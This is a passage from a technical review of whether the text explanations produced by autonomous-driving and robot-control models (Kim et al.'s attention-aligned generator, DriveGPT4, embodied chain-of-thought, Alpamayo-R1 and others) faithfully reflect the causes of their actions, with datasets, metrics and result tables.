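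They first trained the controller on recordings of human driving, then kept its weights fixed while they trained the text generator. For each moment of a video clip, the generator receives a vector of image features with the controller's two commands appended. It writes one word at a time, and before each word it computes a second set of attention weights, over time instead of space, to select the moments that matter for that word. The output is a description followed by a reason, for example that the car slows down because the light is red.

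Because the controller is frozen, training the generator cannot make the driving worse. Text written after the decision cannot affect the driving either. It remains open whether the text correctly describes the cause of the commands.

The two commands help the generator write only the part of the sentence that describes the action. If the predicted acceleration is strongly negative, the generator can write "the car slows down" without using the images. The commands do not contain the reason for slowing down, so the generator has to find it in the image features.

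### Aligning the two attention maps

The explanation therefore depends heavily on which features the generator receives. If the controller brakes because of a pedestrian on the left but the generator receives features from a traffic light on the right, the explanation will probably cite the light. Kim and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this.

In strong alignment, the controller and the generator share one attention map. The generator receives the same weighted image features that the controller used, so it gets almost no information from regions the controller gave almost no weight.

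In weak alignment, the generator computes its own map, and training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's map. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

*D* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ ln(*c*ᵢ / *g*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the controller's weight on region *i* and *g*ᵢ is the text generator's. Suppose the image has three regions containing a pedestrian, a traffic light and a parked car. The controller's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the generator's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then

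*D* = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069 ≈ 0.18

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical maps would give zero. If the generator instead put 0.1 on the pedestrian and 0.7 on the parked car, the divergence would rise to about 1.17 nats. The formula multiplies each term by the controller's weight, so the divergence increases most when the generator neglects a region that the controller weights heavily. Training adds a constant multiple of the divergence to the penalty for choosing the wrong words, so the generator can still depart from the controller's map if this improves the words enough.

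A third version had no penalty, and Kim and colleagues called its output rationalisation. It still received the controller's commands, so their experiments compared "introspective" explanations from generators with aligned attention against rationalisations from a generator without it.

Alignment influences where the generator gets its features, but not what it writes about them. If a pedestrian and a red light both have high weights, the generator may name either. A heavily weighted region may also have had no effect on the controller, as masking experiments on the earlier steering controller showed. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left causal filtering, which removes such regions, for future work.

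### Reasons written by spectators

To train the generator, Kim and colleagues built a dataset called BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation) from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of people driving, about 77 hours of footage. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched the videos and imagined that they were driving instructors. They marked when each action began and ended, and entered what the driver did and why in separate boxes. A typical video lasts 40 seconds and contains three or four actions, and the dataset has more than 26,000 actions.

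The drivers did not give reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are often an observer's rationalisations, and that nobody can obtain a human account of what the controller was doing. The generator therefore learns what a spectator would say about a human driver, then uses this to explain a controller that was not driving the car.

Two workers annotated each of 998 videos, which shows how far spectators agree. In 72% of these videos, the number of actions they marked differed by less than three, an undemanding standard given that most videos contain only three or four actions. The time spans they marked overlapped by 0.63 on average, where 1 would mean identical spans.

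Kim and colleagues compared the wording with CIDEr, a metric developed for image captions. It counts the short word sequences that two sentences share and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. Scores can exceed 100. Where the time spans overlapped well, the two workers' reasons scored 97.49 against each other, compared with 28.39 for reasons paired at random.

Much of this agreement comes from the action alone. In 165 clips, the two workers had described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.72. When Kim and colleagues instead compared reasons from different videos with the same action description, the score was 136.72, about two-thirds as high. Drivers stop for a few common reasons, so someone who knows only that the car stopped can guess the reason fairly well. In the dataset's explanations, forms of "light" occur 6,116 times and forms of "pedestrian"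 only 649 times. A generator that gave a light as the reason for most stops would often match the spectator's words, including when the controller had stopped for something else.

### What alignment improved

Kim and colleagues scored the generated reasons with CIDEr-D, a variant of the CIDEr metric, and also asked people to judge them. The table includes a second setting, which penalises the controller during training for spreading its attention over many regions, so a higher value makes the attention map sparser.

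| Text generator | Sparsity setting | CIDEr-D for reasons | Reasons accepted by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.24 | not rated |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.19 | not rated |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Every aligned version scored higher on CIDEr-D than the unaligned one. The largest gain, from 61.99 to 69.52, is harder to interpret because the sparsity setting also changed. With that setting at zero, strong alignment added only 0.25 points and weak alignment 2.2. Sparser maps may make alignment more useful by pointing the generator to fewer regions. But the sparser controller also supplied different commands and image features, and the results include no unaligned generator built on it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining gain came from alignment.

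The human ratings are less encouraging. Three judges rated the reasons for 250 clips, and a reason passed if at least two considered it correct. The unaligned version passed on 160 clips (64%), strong alignment on 156 (62%) and weak alignment on 165 (66%). Each percentage has a sampling error of about three points, so the ratings are weak evidence that alignment made any difference to people. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment did worse because the controller gives weight to places where something important might appear, such as a spot where a stop sign could stand, and this may confuse the text generator.

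The same judges accepted 91% to 94% of the descriptions. The system was much better at stating what the car did than why.

A clear improvement on either measure would show only that the reasons had become more plausible. CIDEr-D scores a reason by its resemblance to one written by a spectator, and Jacovi and Goldberg rejected that kind of reference answer as a test of faithfulness. The judges had no access to the controller's computation. Both measures can also penalise a truthful sentence when the controller's command differs from what the human driver did. For example, the controller may command braking in a clip where the driver kept going, and a sentence that explains the braking would not match the video.

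Kim and colleagues conclude only that alignment improves "plausibility from a human perspective", but one of their examples suggests that it may also make explanations more faithful. The controller's attention fell on a slow vehicle ahead, and the aligned generators cited that vehicle, while the unaligned one wrote that the car was turning right. Testing whether the vehicle caused the command would require masking it and running the controller again. Doing this for a large sample of sentences would test the explanations' faithfulness, which the caption scores do not measure.

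Sparser attention also had a cost. The table gives the controller's mean error at each setting.

| Sparsity setting | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 6.94 |

The setting that produced the best text, 100, increased the acceleration error by 17% and barely changed the course error. Text generated for a frozen controller cannot change its commands, but a developer who picks the controller with the best explanation scores will get one that predicts acceleration less accurately.

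### Choosing the reason from a list

Gomes and colleagues, whose faulty car stopped in the rain while the explanation cited a red light, worried about explanations from a separate observer model. They expected explanations built into the main model to remain truthful. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early system of this kind. Its network picks reasons from a list, which also avoids the problem of scoring free text.

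The BDD-OIA dataset contains 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the clips using four actions and 21 reasons. The labels cover every action the scene permits, not just what the driver did, so an image can have several correct actions. For example, a right turn may have been possible even if the driver went straight on.

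The network looks for objects in the last frame of a clip and scores each one for its relevance to the action. It combines the ten highest-scoring objects with features of the whole scene, and final layers compute the actions and the reasons together. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

*L* = *L*(actions) + *λ* *L*(reasons)

With *λ* = 0 the network learns only the actions, and with *λ* = 1 both errors count equally. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed labels and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

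| Action | Trained on actions only | Trained on actions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 0.783 | 0.829 |
| Stop or slow down | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Turn or change lane left | 0.419 | 0.630 |
| Turn or change lane right | 0.568 | 0.634 |
| Overall | 0.675 | 0.734 |

The network was clearly better at choosing actions when it also learned to give reasons. The paper attributes this partly to the causal content of the reasons and partly to regularisation, in which the extra labels discourage the network from memorising accidental features of its training images. Regularisation fits the results, since the gains were largest for left and right, the actions with the fewest examples. To separate the two explanations, one could train the network on 21 labels that describe the same images but have no bearing on the action, such as the colour of parked cars. If the actions improved just as much,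 the causal content would not be the explanation.

Neither explanation would make the displayed reason faithful, because the network computes the actions and the reasons from the same features, another case of the common-cause structure. If a developer deleted the 21 reason outputs after training, the network would still choose the same actions.

The reasons were also much less accurate than the actions. Their overall F1 score was 0.422, but the average across the 21 categories was 0.208, which suggests that the network did badly on the rarer reasons. The most common reason, a green traffic light, has 7,805 examples, while the absence of a lane on the left has 150. Training the network on actions as well barely improved the reasons, which scored 0.418 when it learned them alone. A car using this network could therefore often choose a permissible action and display the wrong reason for it.

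Some of these errors may lie in the labels. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, leaving 11,300 images, about half the original number. A model that reproduces the labels well may therefore also reproduce their mistakes about the scene.

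### When the reason does determine the action

Developers can tie the action to the stated reasons by computing it from them. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network first predicts which reasons apply, and fixed rules then turn them into an action. This makes the stated reason part of the cause by design, but the reason can still be wrong when the action is right. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a model trained on BDD-OIA can mistake a pedestrian for a red light with no loss of accuracy, because both require the car to stop.

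*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) works through a simplified version with three reasons: a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network learns to report a pedestrian whenever the image contains either one. It will stop for every red light and pedestrian, so its actions are always correct, but its "pedestrian" output means "pedestrian or red light". Another network could report a red light in both cases instead. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts.

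*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts three reasons for moving forward in the full dataset. Any combination of one or more of these reasons leads to the same label, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations. The network cannot learn which of the seven applies from correct actions alone, so it also needs correct labels for the reasons. Without them, the car at the crossing might display the variable that triggered its braking under the wrong name. A passenger who read "pedestrian" would then be wrong about what was in the street, even though the display faithfully reported the computation.

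### Commentary and control from one language model

Large language models removed the need for a fixed list. *DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a driving system built on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The system converts eight video frames into tokens, receives the car's current speed as text, and generates both answers to questions about the drive and control signals as text. In one example, the car is moving at 2.15 metres per second. The system outputs, in order, that the car is slowing to a stop, that the light ahead has turned red, and that the next speed will be 2.09 and the turning angle zero.

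The model is still trained on reasons given by spectators. About 16,000 of its 56,000 driving examples come directly from BDD-X. ChatGPT wrote the other 40,000 without access to the video, using the coordinates of detected objects, the recorded control signals, and the spectators' descriptions and reasons. Many of these conversations are therefore second-hand rationalisations. Xu and colleagues also warn that training on the driving examples alone might leave the model prone to reporting vehicles or traffic lights that do not exist, so they added 223,000 general examples to reduce this risk.

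On BDD-X, DriveGPT4's reasons had a CIDEr score of 98.71, compared with 80.00 for ADAPT, the earlier system with two output branches. But 1,202 of the 1,809 test clips were easy, showing cars that were parked, stopped, driving forward or doing something similar. DriveGPT4's description and reason together scored 113.20 on these clips but only 57.29 on the hard ones, which include turns and changing traffic lights and are where a passenger would be more likely to want an explanation.

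Its control predictions also improved on ADAPT's. Root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, fell from 3.02 to 1.30 metres per second for speed and from 11.98 to 8.98 degrees for turning angle. The speed result needs some caution because the model is given the current speed and predicts only the next step. In the example above, its forecast was only 0.06 metres per second below the speed it had been given. Training without the ChatGPT conversations raised the speed error to 1.69 metres per second. As with BDD-OIA, extra language training seems to have helped with control, but removing the conversations also removed most of the driving examples.

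None of these scores measures whether the model's reasons affect its driving, and Xu and colleagues did not test this. They also removed clips whose written reason was inconsistent with the recorded control signals. This is a sensible way to clean the data, but it means the two agree in every test clip, so a model that predicted each separately from the video could do well on both.

The evaluation was open loop, meaning the model made predictions about recorded drives and did not control a car. In a closed-loop evaluation, the predictions control the car and therefore change what its cameras record next. The British company Wayve tested LINGO-2 in closed loop on real roads. According to the announcement in Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, the model links vision, language and action to "explain and determine driving behavior", and was the first vision-language-action model tested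 on public roads.

Closed-loop driving makes explanations easier to check in one respect, because the commentary concerns the system's own motion instead of a human driver's. However, "determine" could mean either that text given to the model affects the driving or that the commentary it produces does. If a passenger typed an instruction and the route changed, that would show only the first. Similarly, a robot's ability to follow a line drawn by a person does not show that it follows lines it draws itself.

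In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, argue that a driving model's ability to answer questions is useful only if its answers are consistent with its actions. This agreement is easier to establish than faithfulness, but it isn't guaranteed even when one model produces both outputs. DriveGPT4 also has a closed-loop successor, *DriveGPT4-V2*, which Xu et al. (2025) evaluated in the driving simulator CARLA.

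### What the order of the outputs allows

When one language model writes both the control signals and the reason, their order determines which can affect the other, because the model computes each token from everything before it in the conversation. If it writes the control signals first, the reason can draw on them but cannot affect them, as with the frozen controller. If a developer asks for the two in separate conversations, neither can affect the other, and any agreement must come from the shared video and the model's training.

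In the DriveGPT4 example, the explanation about the red light is already in the conversation when the model computes the speed of 2.09, so it could have influenced that speed. If the user had asked for the speed before asking why, the same words would have been a rationalisation. To tell which kind of explanation a system gives, one therefore has to know the order in which it produced its outputs, not just its name and architecture.

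Because the model gives its reason before it predicts the speed, the reason could influence the prediction, but the video and the current speed may be enough to make it. A simple first check would be to ask for the speed on the same clips with and without the earlier question about the reason. If the predictions differed, the added conversation would have had some effect, though perhaps only because it made the prompt longer. If they were the same, the model might still have reached the same reason internally without writing it down.

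## Text generated before the action

DriveGPT4 gave its reason before the speed only because the user asked for the reason first. Reasoning VLAs are trained to always generate text before the action, so the text can influence what the robot does.

### From the plan to the motor command

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a robot arm's policy to generate text before acting. They started from OpenVLA, whose language model outputs each motor command as seven tokens, one for each number in the command. OpenVLA sorts each number into one of 256 bins, each with its own token. It normally produces these seven tokens directly from the camera image and the instruction.

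Before the action, the new policy writes text in a fixed order. It restates the task, lists the steps of a plan, picks the next subtask and gives a simple movement, such as "move left". It then writes the pixel position of the gripper and the name and box coordinates of each object in the scene, followed by the seven action tokens. In one example, the arm has to put a black bowl in a blue sink. The plan is to move to the bowl, pick it up, move to the sink and drop it there. The current subtask is to reach the bowl, and the movement is to the right because the bowl is to the robot's right.

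The lines of text become progressively more specific. Zawalski and colleagues wanted the coordinates to make the policy attend closely to the image before acting. The motor command can depend on every line, but it can also depend directly on the image and the instruction.

### Reasons written after the movement

To train this policy, the researchers needed examples that included reasons, which robot datasets rarely contain. They used Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm remotely. Writing reasons by hand for its 2.5 million time steps would have been impractical, so the researchers used other models to generate them over seven days.

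A vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector used the description to draw the boxes around the objects. A program matched the arm's recorded motion over the next four time steps to one of 729 movement phrases. Two more models located the gripper. Google's language model Gemini 1.0 then used the instruction, the scene description and the movement phrases to write the plan, the current subtask and a short explanation of each movement.

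Gemini therefore had access to the movement it was explaining. Nobody asked the people who had steered the arm for their reasons, and the policy that would later write such explanations did not exist yet. The labels are reconstructed reasons, similar to those in BDD-X, except that a language model wrote them instead of a human observer.

The policy's own text may still be faithful, since the policy writes "move right" before it moves and could well rely on those words. But the training examples cannot have taught it to report how it chooses its actions, because they contain no information about that. The movement phrase also comes from the same recording as the motor command, so the two could agree without either influencing the other, as with drawn paths.

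### What the text added

Zawalski and colleagues tested each policy in 314 trials on a real robot arm. Many of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects, spatial relations or indirect instructions, such as picking up any object that is not yellow. Each percentage in the table has a standard error of about four points.

| Policy | Familiar camera view | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no text | 44% | 30% |
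| Plan and subtask only | 48% | 48% |
| Full text | 66% | 64% |
| RT-2-X, no text, larger model and more data | 47% | 48% |

OpenVLA and the full-text policy shared a base model and demonstrations, so the reasoning text is a good explanation for the difference between them. From the familiar camera view, writing only the plan and subtask hardly helped. Most of the improvement came when the policy also wrote the movement, the gripper position and the boxes.

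The reasoning is functional in Foutter and colleagues' terms. These results do not show whether the policy relies on its text while it acts, because learning to write about objects and movements could also have improved how it processes images.

The text helped people diagnose failures. In one case, the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, and the text showed that the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could deviate from the plan it has generated, although they found that text and action were often strongly correlated. In the hammer case, the wrong label may have sent the arm to the wrong tool, or a single recognition error may have produced both the label and the movement.

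### Correcting the robot by rewriting its text

A further experiment by Zawalski and colleagues tests more directly whether the reasoning text affects the robot's actions. The three tasks, chosen to be hard, were putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object and picking up an object that is not yellow. On its own, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts. The researchers then let a human operator interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning text to reflect the remark, and the policy continued from the new text, which stayed fixed for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

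OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one correction per attempt, but they have no reasoning text to rewrite, so ChatGPT incorporated the correction into the instruction. Neither model benefited as much.

The correction replaces the policy's own reasoning, unlike a line that a person draws for MolmoAct, so the experiment is direct evidence that the content of the reasoning text can change what the arm does. However, the corrections supplied true information that the policy had missed, and a person watching chose when to supply it. In an ordinary attempt, the text mostly repeats what the image already shows, so the policy might make the same movement from the image alone. A stricter test would insert false text and check whether the arm follows it.

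### Three routes from the text to the action

Later designs differ in how the text reaches the part of the system that computes the action. *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both text and action. The model generates the text one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. It then computes all the numbers of the action at once, and each number can depend on the others. The action can also depend on the images, the instruction and all of the text.

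When Yin and colleagues trained a VLA called π0-FAST to write text and actions one token at a time, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 85.5% to 81.3%, and it took four times as long to respond. With the new decoder, the text-first policy reached 96.8%. Much of this improvement is unrelated to reasoning, because the same design scored 92.7% when trained without text. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 93.8% without text and 97.0% with it. The text therefore seems to add about three points, a much smaller gain than Zawalski and colleagues found, though these tasks leave little room for improvement.

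The driving system in *ORION* (2025) has a narrower connection between text and action. Its language model takes in compressed scene features, information from earlier frames and the user's instruction, then reasons in text and generates a planning token. A separate planner generates possible trajectories from that token's internal vector. The text can affect the trajectories only through the planning token, but the language model can also put information into the token directly from the scene features. The planner could therefore receive everything it needs even if none of it came from the text. This may be why ORION's braking did not follow the substitute texts that Nguyen and colleagues gave it.

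In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the action expert reads the language model's cache, so it has access to the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. It doesn't write a trajectory token by token. It starts with random numbers in place of the accelerations and curvatures for the next six seconds or so, and adjusts them in ten steps:

*a*ₜ₊₀.₁ = *a*ₜ + 0.1 *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, *Reason*)

Here *a*ₜ is the partly adjusted sequence, *o* stands for the images and recent motion, *Reason* is the text, and *v* is the direction of adjustment the network predicts. The network learns *v* by predicting the direction from random noise to recorded driving, given a mixture of the two. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts the accelerations and curvatures into positions on the road.

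Like the expression *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*), this formula does not specify how much the text matters, and the training procedure does little to determine it. NVIDIA also trains Alpamayo's language model to write the trajectory as 128 tokens after the reasons, in order to couple the reasons to the motion. When the car drives, however, its trajectory comes from the action expert, not from those tokens, and NVIDIA does not use the expert's errors to adjust the language model during training. The expert has to learn how much weight to give the text in the cache. A later reinforcement learning stage rewards agreement between text and motion.

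### Keeping later events out of the stated cause

Alpamayo-R1 learns to give reasons for its driving decisions from Chain of Causation, a dataset of 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA designed the dataset to correct three faults in the text of earlier driving datasets. That text was often vague, with phrases such as "be cautious". It included circumstances irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. It also sometimes included events that happened after the decision, because annotators had watched the whole clip.

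Suppose a driver slows down for a bend and a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds later. An annotator who has seen both events may write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. A model trained on such examples learns to name causes that were not visible when the driver made the decision.

NVIDIA's solution is to split the clip at the moment of decision. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the split comes half a second before the braking starts. The two seconds before the split are the history, and the six seconds after it are the future. Human annotators first go through the history and mark anything that might influence the decision, such as a cyclist or a stop sign. They then use the full clip to choose the driver's next decision from a fixed list that includes yielding, following another car and changing lanes. Finally, they write a short text that connects this decision to causes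 marked in the history, adding the route or traffic rules where these apply.

A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors also review 10% to 20% of them. One of their rules is to favor the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another stopped car, the reason is the other car, not the red light at the front of the queue.

People verify only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a program finds the moments when the car's motion changes, and a vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the labels. The prompt limits the model to looking for causes in the two seconds of history. The model then uses the later video and the recorded trajectory to work out what the driver decided.

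If the labelling model follows its prompt, the split should prevent the text from mentioning the pedestrian who has not yet appeared. Some hindsight remains, because whoever writes the final text knows what the driver did next and chooses among the earlier causes accordingly. For example, if a cyclist and a pothole were both visible on the right and the car moved left, either would be a sensible reason, but the recording does not show the driver's actual reason.

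NVIDIA reports that these structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form text on the quality of their cause-and-effect links. GPT-5 did the scoring by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers agreed with people's 92% of the time. This is a reasonable check on whether the labels make sense, but it would be more convincing if GPT-5 had not also helped write them. It cannot show whether the labels give the drivers' reasons, let alone whether the trained model's text gives the model's reasons.

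The labels improved the predicted trajectories. The table shows results for a small version of the model that also received route information. NVIDIA had each model predict six trajectories and counted only the best one. The figures are that trajectory's average displacement error over six seconds, in metres. The model in the middle row writes meta-actions, coarse descriptions of the motion such as "gentle decelerate", before the trajectory.

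| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Meta-actions, then trajectory | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Reasons, then trajectory | 0.794 | 0.868 |

In difficult scenes, about half of the improvement came from the meta-actions alone, which give no reasons. The rest came with the causal text, but that text also states a decision, so it is hard to say how much the causes themselves contributed. However, in the small model without route information, meta-actions made the predictions slightly worse.

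NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests in 75 demanding simulated scenes. Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often than a model that produced only trajectories, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users.

### What the text does during training

All these comparisons are between a policy that learned to write text and one that didn't. The policies differ both in what they learned and in what they do while acting. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) separated these two differences in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*.

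The researchers considered three reasons why text might help a robot. Learning to write about objects and movements might give the policy better internal representations of the scene. The text might make learning easier, because a motor command is easier to derive from "move left" than from a raw image. Or the extra tokens might simply give the network more computation before it acts. They designed training methods to test each idea and compared the resulting policies with an ordinary VLA on versions of LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks.

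| Training method | Output before acting | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to write the text, then learn to act | None | +5.4 |
| Receive the text as input, never learn to write it | None | +2.9 |
| Learn to write and to act from separate examples | None | +1.9 |
| Add meaningless tokens | Meaningless tokens | −3.8 |

The first three policies improved without generating any text at run time. Meaningless tokens made the robot perform worse, although filler tokens had helped language models solve algorithmic problems. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit, at least for the fairly small model in this experiment. The results best support the first idea, that learning to produce the text improves the policy's representations.

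Reasoning dropout was the most successful of the new methods. Some training examples contain the text followed by the action, and others contain only the action, so the policy learns to act with or without writing text first. On the standard version of LIBERO-90, it succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing text, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote it. Letting it write text first brought no real advantage. Chen and colleagues suspect that the 90 tasks are so similar that the policy absorbed the reasoning into its weights.

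On a real arm, by contrast, the dropout policy did better with its text switched on in the more varied Bridge tasks. Without the text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that writing down boxes and movements might prevent. The policy that always wrote text did best. Learning first to write the text and then to act also beat the ordinary VLA, and worked better than dropout in most of these tests. Chen and colleagues describe Google's Gemini Robotics as combining two of these ideas, because its developers trained the base model on data about the physical world and then turned it into a policy that reasons.

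*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, repeated this kind of analysis on a much larger scale. The researchers assembled 978,743 robot trajectories with reasoning labels, about 2,600 hours, and also tested each line of text separately. On VLABench, a demanding simulated benchmark, a policy without text succeeded 19.0% of the time. Writing the movement first added 4.1 points, and writing a path for the gripper as image coordinates added 4.8. The goal, the plan, the subtask, the written reasoning and the boxes each lowered success by about a point when used alone. All the lines together added 8.2 points.

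These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Zawalski and colleagues, who added the movement, the gripper position and the boxes all at once, so the movement may have produced much of their gain. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants to use the text as an explanation. The line that gives a reason is the one a person would most want to read, and it did not improve the robot's performance on its own. It helped a little when combined with the movement, and the two together added 5.2 points.

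The labels can also make a policy worse, because object detectors make mistakes and a box may jump between two nearly identical frames. The paper calls this harm "CoT contamination". When a policy was pre-trained on Bridge data with automatic labels, learning to write boxes lowered its success on VLABench by 6.1 points, and learning to write gripper positions lowered it by 5.6. Reasoning dropout reduced these losses to about one point. Even with dropout, a policy that wrote text and action tokens in sequence got worse as the researchers added more datasets. With four datasets, it lost 2.2 to 3.6 points on every part of VLABench. The paper attributes this to errors in the text carrying over into the action tokens that follow.

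The resulting model, ERVLA, is therefore trained on reasoning text but normally acts without generating any. Acting this way, it succeeded 86.9% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions. A version trained without reasoning text succeeded 70.8% of the time.

Reasoning text can thus make a robot more capable without explaining any particular movement, because the benefit may come from how the text shaped the network's weights during training. The text a robot displays can come from the same improved representations as its movement and still have no influence on that movement. The Bridge results show that text can also matter at run time, so its influence has to be checked for each policy and perhaps for each type of task.

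Suppose a robot trained with dropout knocks over a glass with its text switched off, and an engineer replays the scene with the text on to find out why. In the replay, the policy computes its action from a longer input that includes the text it has generated. Even if the glass falls again, that text comes from a different computation than the one that caused the accident.

### Speed, and reasoning that nobody can read

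Generating text before each action slows a policy down, which gives developers a reason to leave the text out. OpenVLA generates 7 tokens per action, while the text-writing policy built by Zawalski and colleagues generates 350. Chen and colleagues measured 1 to 1.2 actions per second for a text-writing policy on a data-centre chip with optimised software. The same kind of model without text produced 3 to 4 actions per second on a consumer graphics card without that optimisation.

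A policy can save time by writing its text less often. Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level lines, such as the plan and subtask, fixed for five steps. This made the policy 24% faster, and it succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% when it rewrote everything at each step. They also ran two copies of the policy in parallel, one updating the plan while the other acted, which was 40% faster and succeeded 65% of the time. With only 25 trials per method, the results show no obvious harm from either shortcut, but they don't establish which is best. The shortcuts also limit what the text can explain. If an object slips from the gripper just after the policy has written its plan, the next few movements respond to a new image while the displayed text still describes the old one.

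Alpamayo-R1 is faster. NVIDIA reports that it took 99 milliseconds to get from input to trajectory in road tests, partly because its action expert produces the trajectory much more quickly than a language model could write 128 tokens.

Other developers have kept an intermediate reasoning step but do not express it in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling a robot. A step such as "finish the first subtask" covers many successive movements and barely constrains the next one. Words are also poor at conveying exact distances and forces. Their policy instead generates a small set of vectors, which they call continuous thoughts, and uses them to help compute the action without ever converting them into text.

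During training, the model compresses its thoughts into codes, and a second copy of the model, a slowly updated average of the first, has to predict the right action using the same codes. Wu and colleagues call the reasoning "verifiable" because of this test, but it checks only whether the codes are useful for predicting actions. Both copies also receive the camera images, so a good prediction does not show how much the thoughts contributed.

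The method does seem to help robots adapt. On LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark with altered conditions, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for π0.5. The gains were largest when objects had moved, from 26.8% to 39.3%, and when the task had changed, from 24.8% to 37.1%. On two real robots, success at subtasks was 26.3% and 40.4% higher than with π0.5.

Hidden vectors may well influence the action more than a sentence does, and a researcher can still alter them and observe the effect, but an operator cannot read them. A developer could train another network to translate the vectors into sentences, or have the model do so on request, as with DualCoT-VLA. Those sentences would not be part of the computation that produces the action. Like the text from the generator that Kim and colleagues attached to their frozen controller, they could leave out whatever mattered most and still read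 well.

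## Checking the text against the scene and the motion

A recording of a drive is enough to check an explanation's grounding and its text-action agreement. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, checked both for Alpamayo-R1. They ran the model three times on each of 100 real driving clips, which gave 300 texts with their trajectories. Most scores were low, partly because of the model and partly because of how the study defined its measures.

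### Objects named and objects present

A text can be wrong about objects in two ways. It can name something that isn't there, which researchers call a hallucination, or leave out something that is. Mayumu and colleagues combine both errors in one score, entity fidelity:

*F* = |*N* ∩ *P*| / |*N* ∪ *R*|

Here *N* is the set of kinds of object the text names, *P* is the set of kinds present in the scene, and *R* is the set of kinds in *P* close enough to count as relevant. The vertical bars give the number of members in a set. Naming a kind of object that isn't in the scene, or leaving out a relevant one, increases the denominator but not the numerator.

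If there is a car ahead, another car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, the text "keep distance to the lead vehicle" mentions one of three relevant kinds of object and scores 1/3. If it also mentioned a nonexistent cyclist, it would score 1/4. The first text gets a low score even though it may give exactly the right reason.

A program searched Alpamayo-R1's texts for keywords and compared them with automatic labels of the objects around the car. In the 282 runs that had such labels, entity fidelity averaged 35.3%. The hallucination rate was only 8.9%, or 25 instances, so omissions must account for most of the low score.

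An omission is a fault only if the object mattered to the decision. The study counted every pedestrian within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side as relevant, including people on the pavement and people the car had already passed. The 94 missed pedestrians it reports are 94 of the 282 runs, and each clip was run three times, so one pedestrian may be counted three times. NVIDIA also trained Alpamayo-R1 on short texts that leave out anything irrelevant to the decision. Some of the 94 omissions may have been dangerous, but readers can't tell which from the count.

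Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by building scenes in the CARLA simulator with exactly one critical feature each. When a pedestrian stood in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo-R1 mentioned the pedestrian 75% of the time and ORION 25%. Those omissions are clearly faults. When a stopped car stood in the next lane, Alpamayo-R1 mentioned it 99% of the time from a distance but only 57% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, when it was no longer relevant. ORION mentioned it every time at that range. ORION would therefore score better on a simple count of omissions, although leaving out an irrelevant car arguably improves the explanation.

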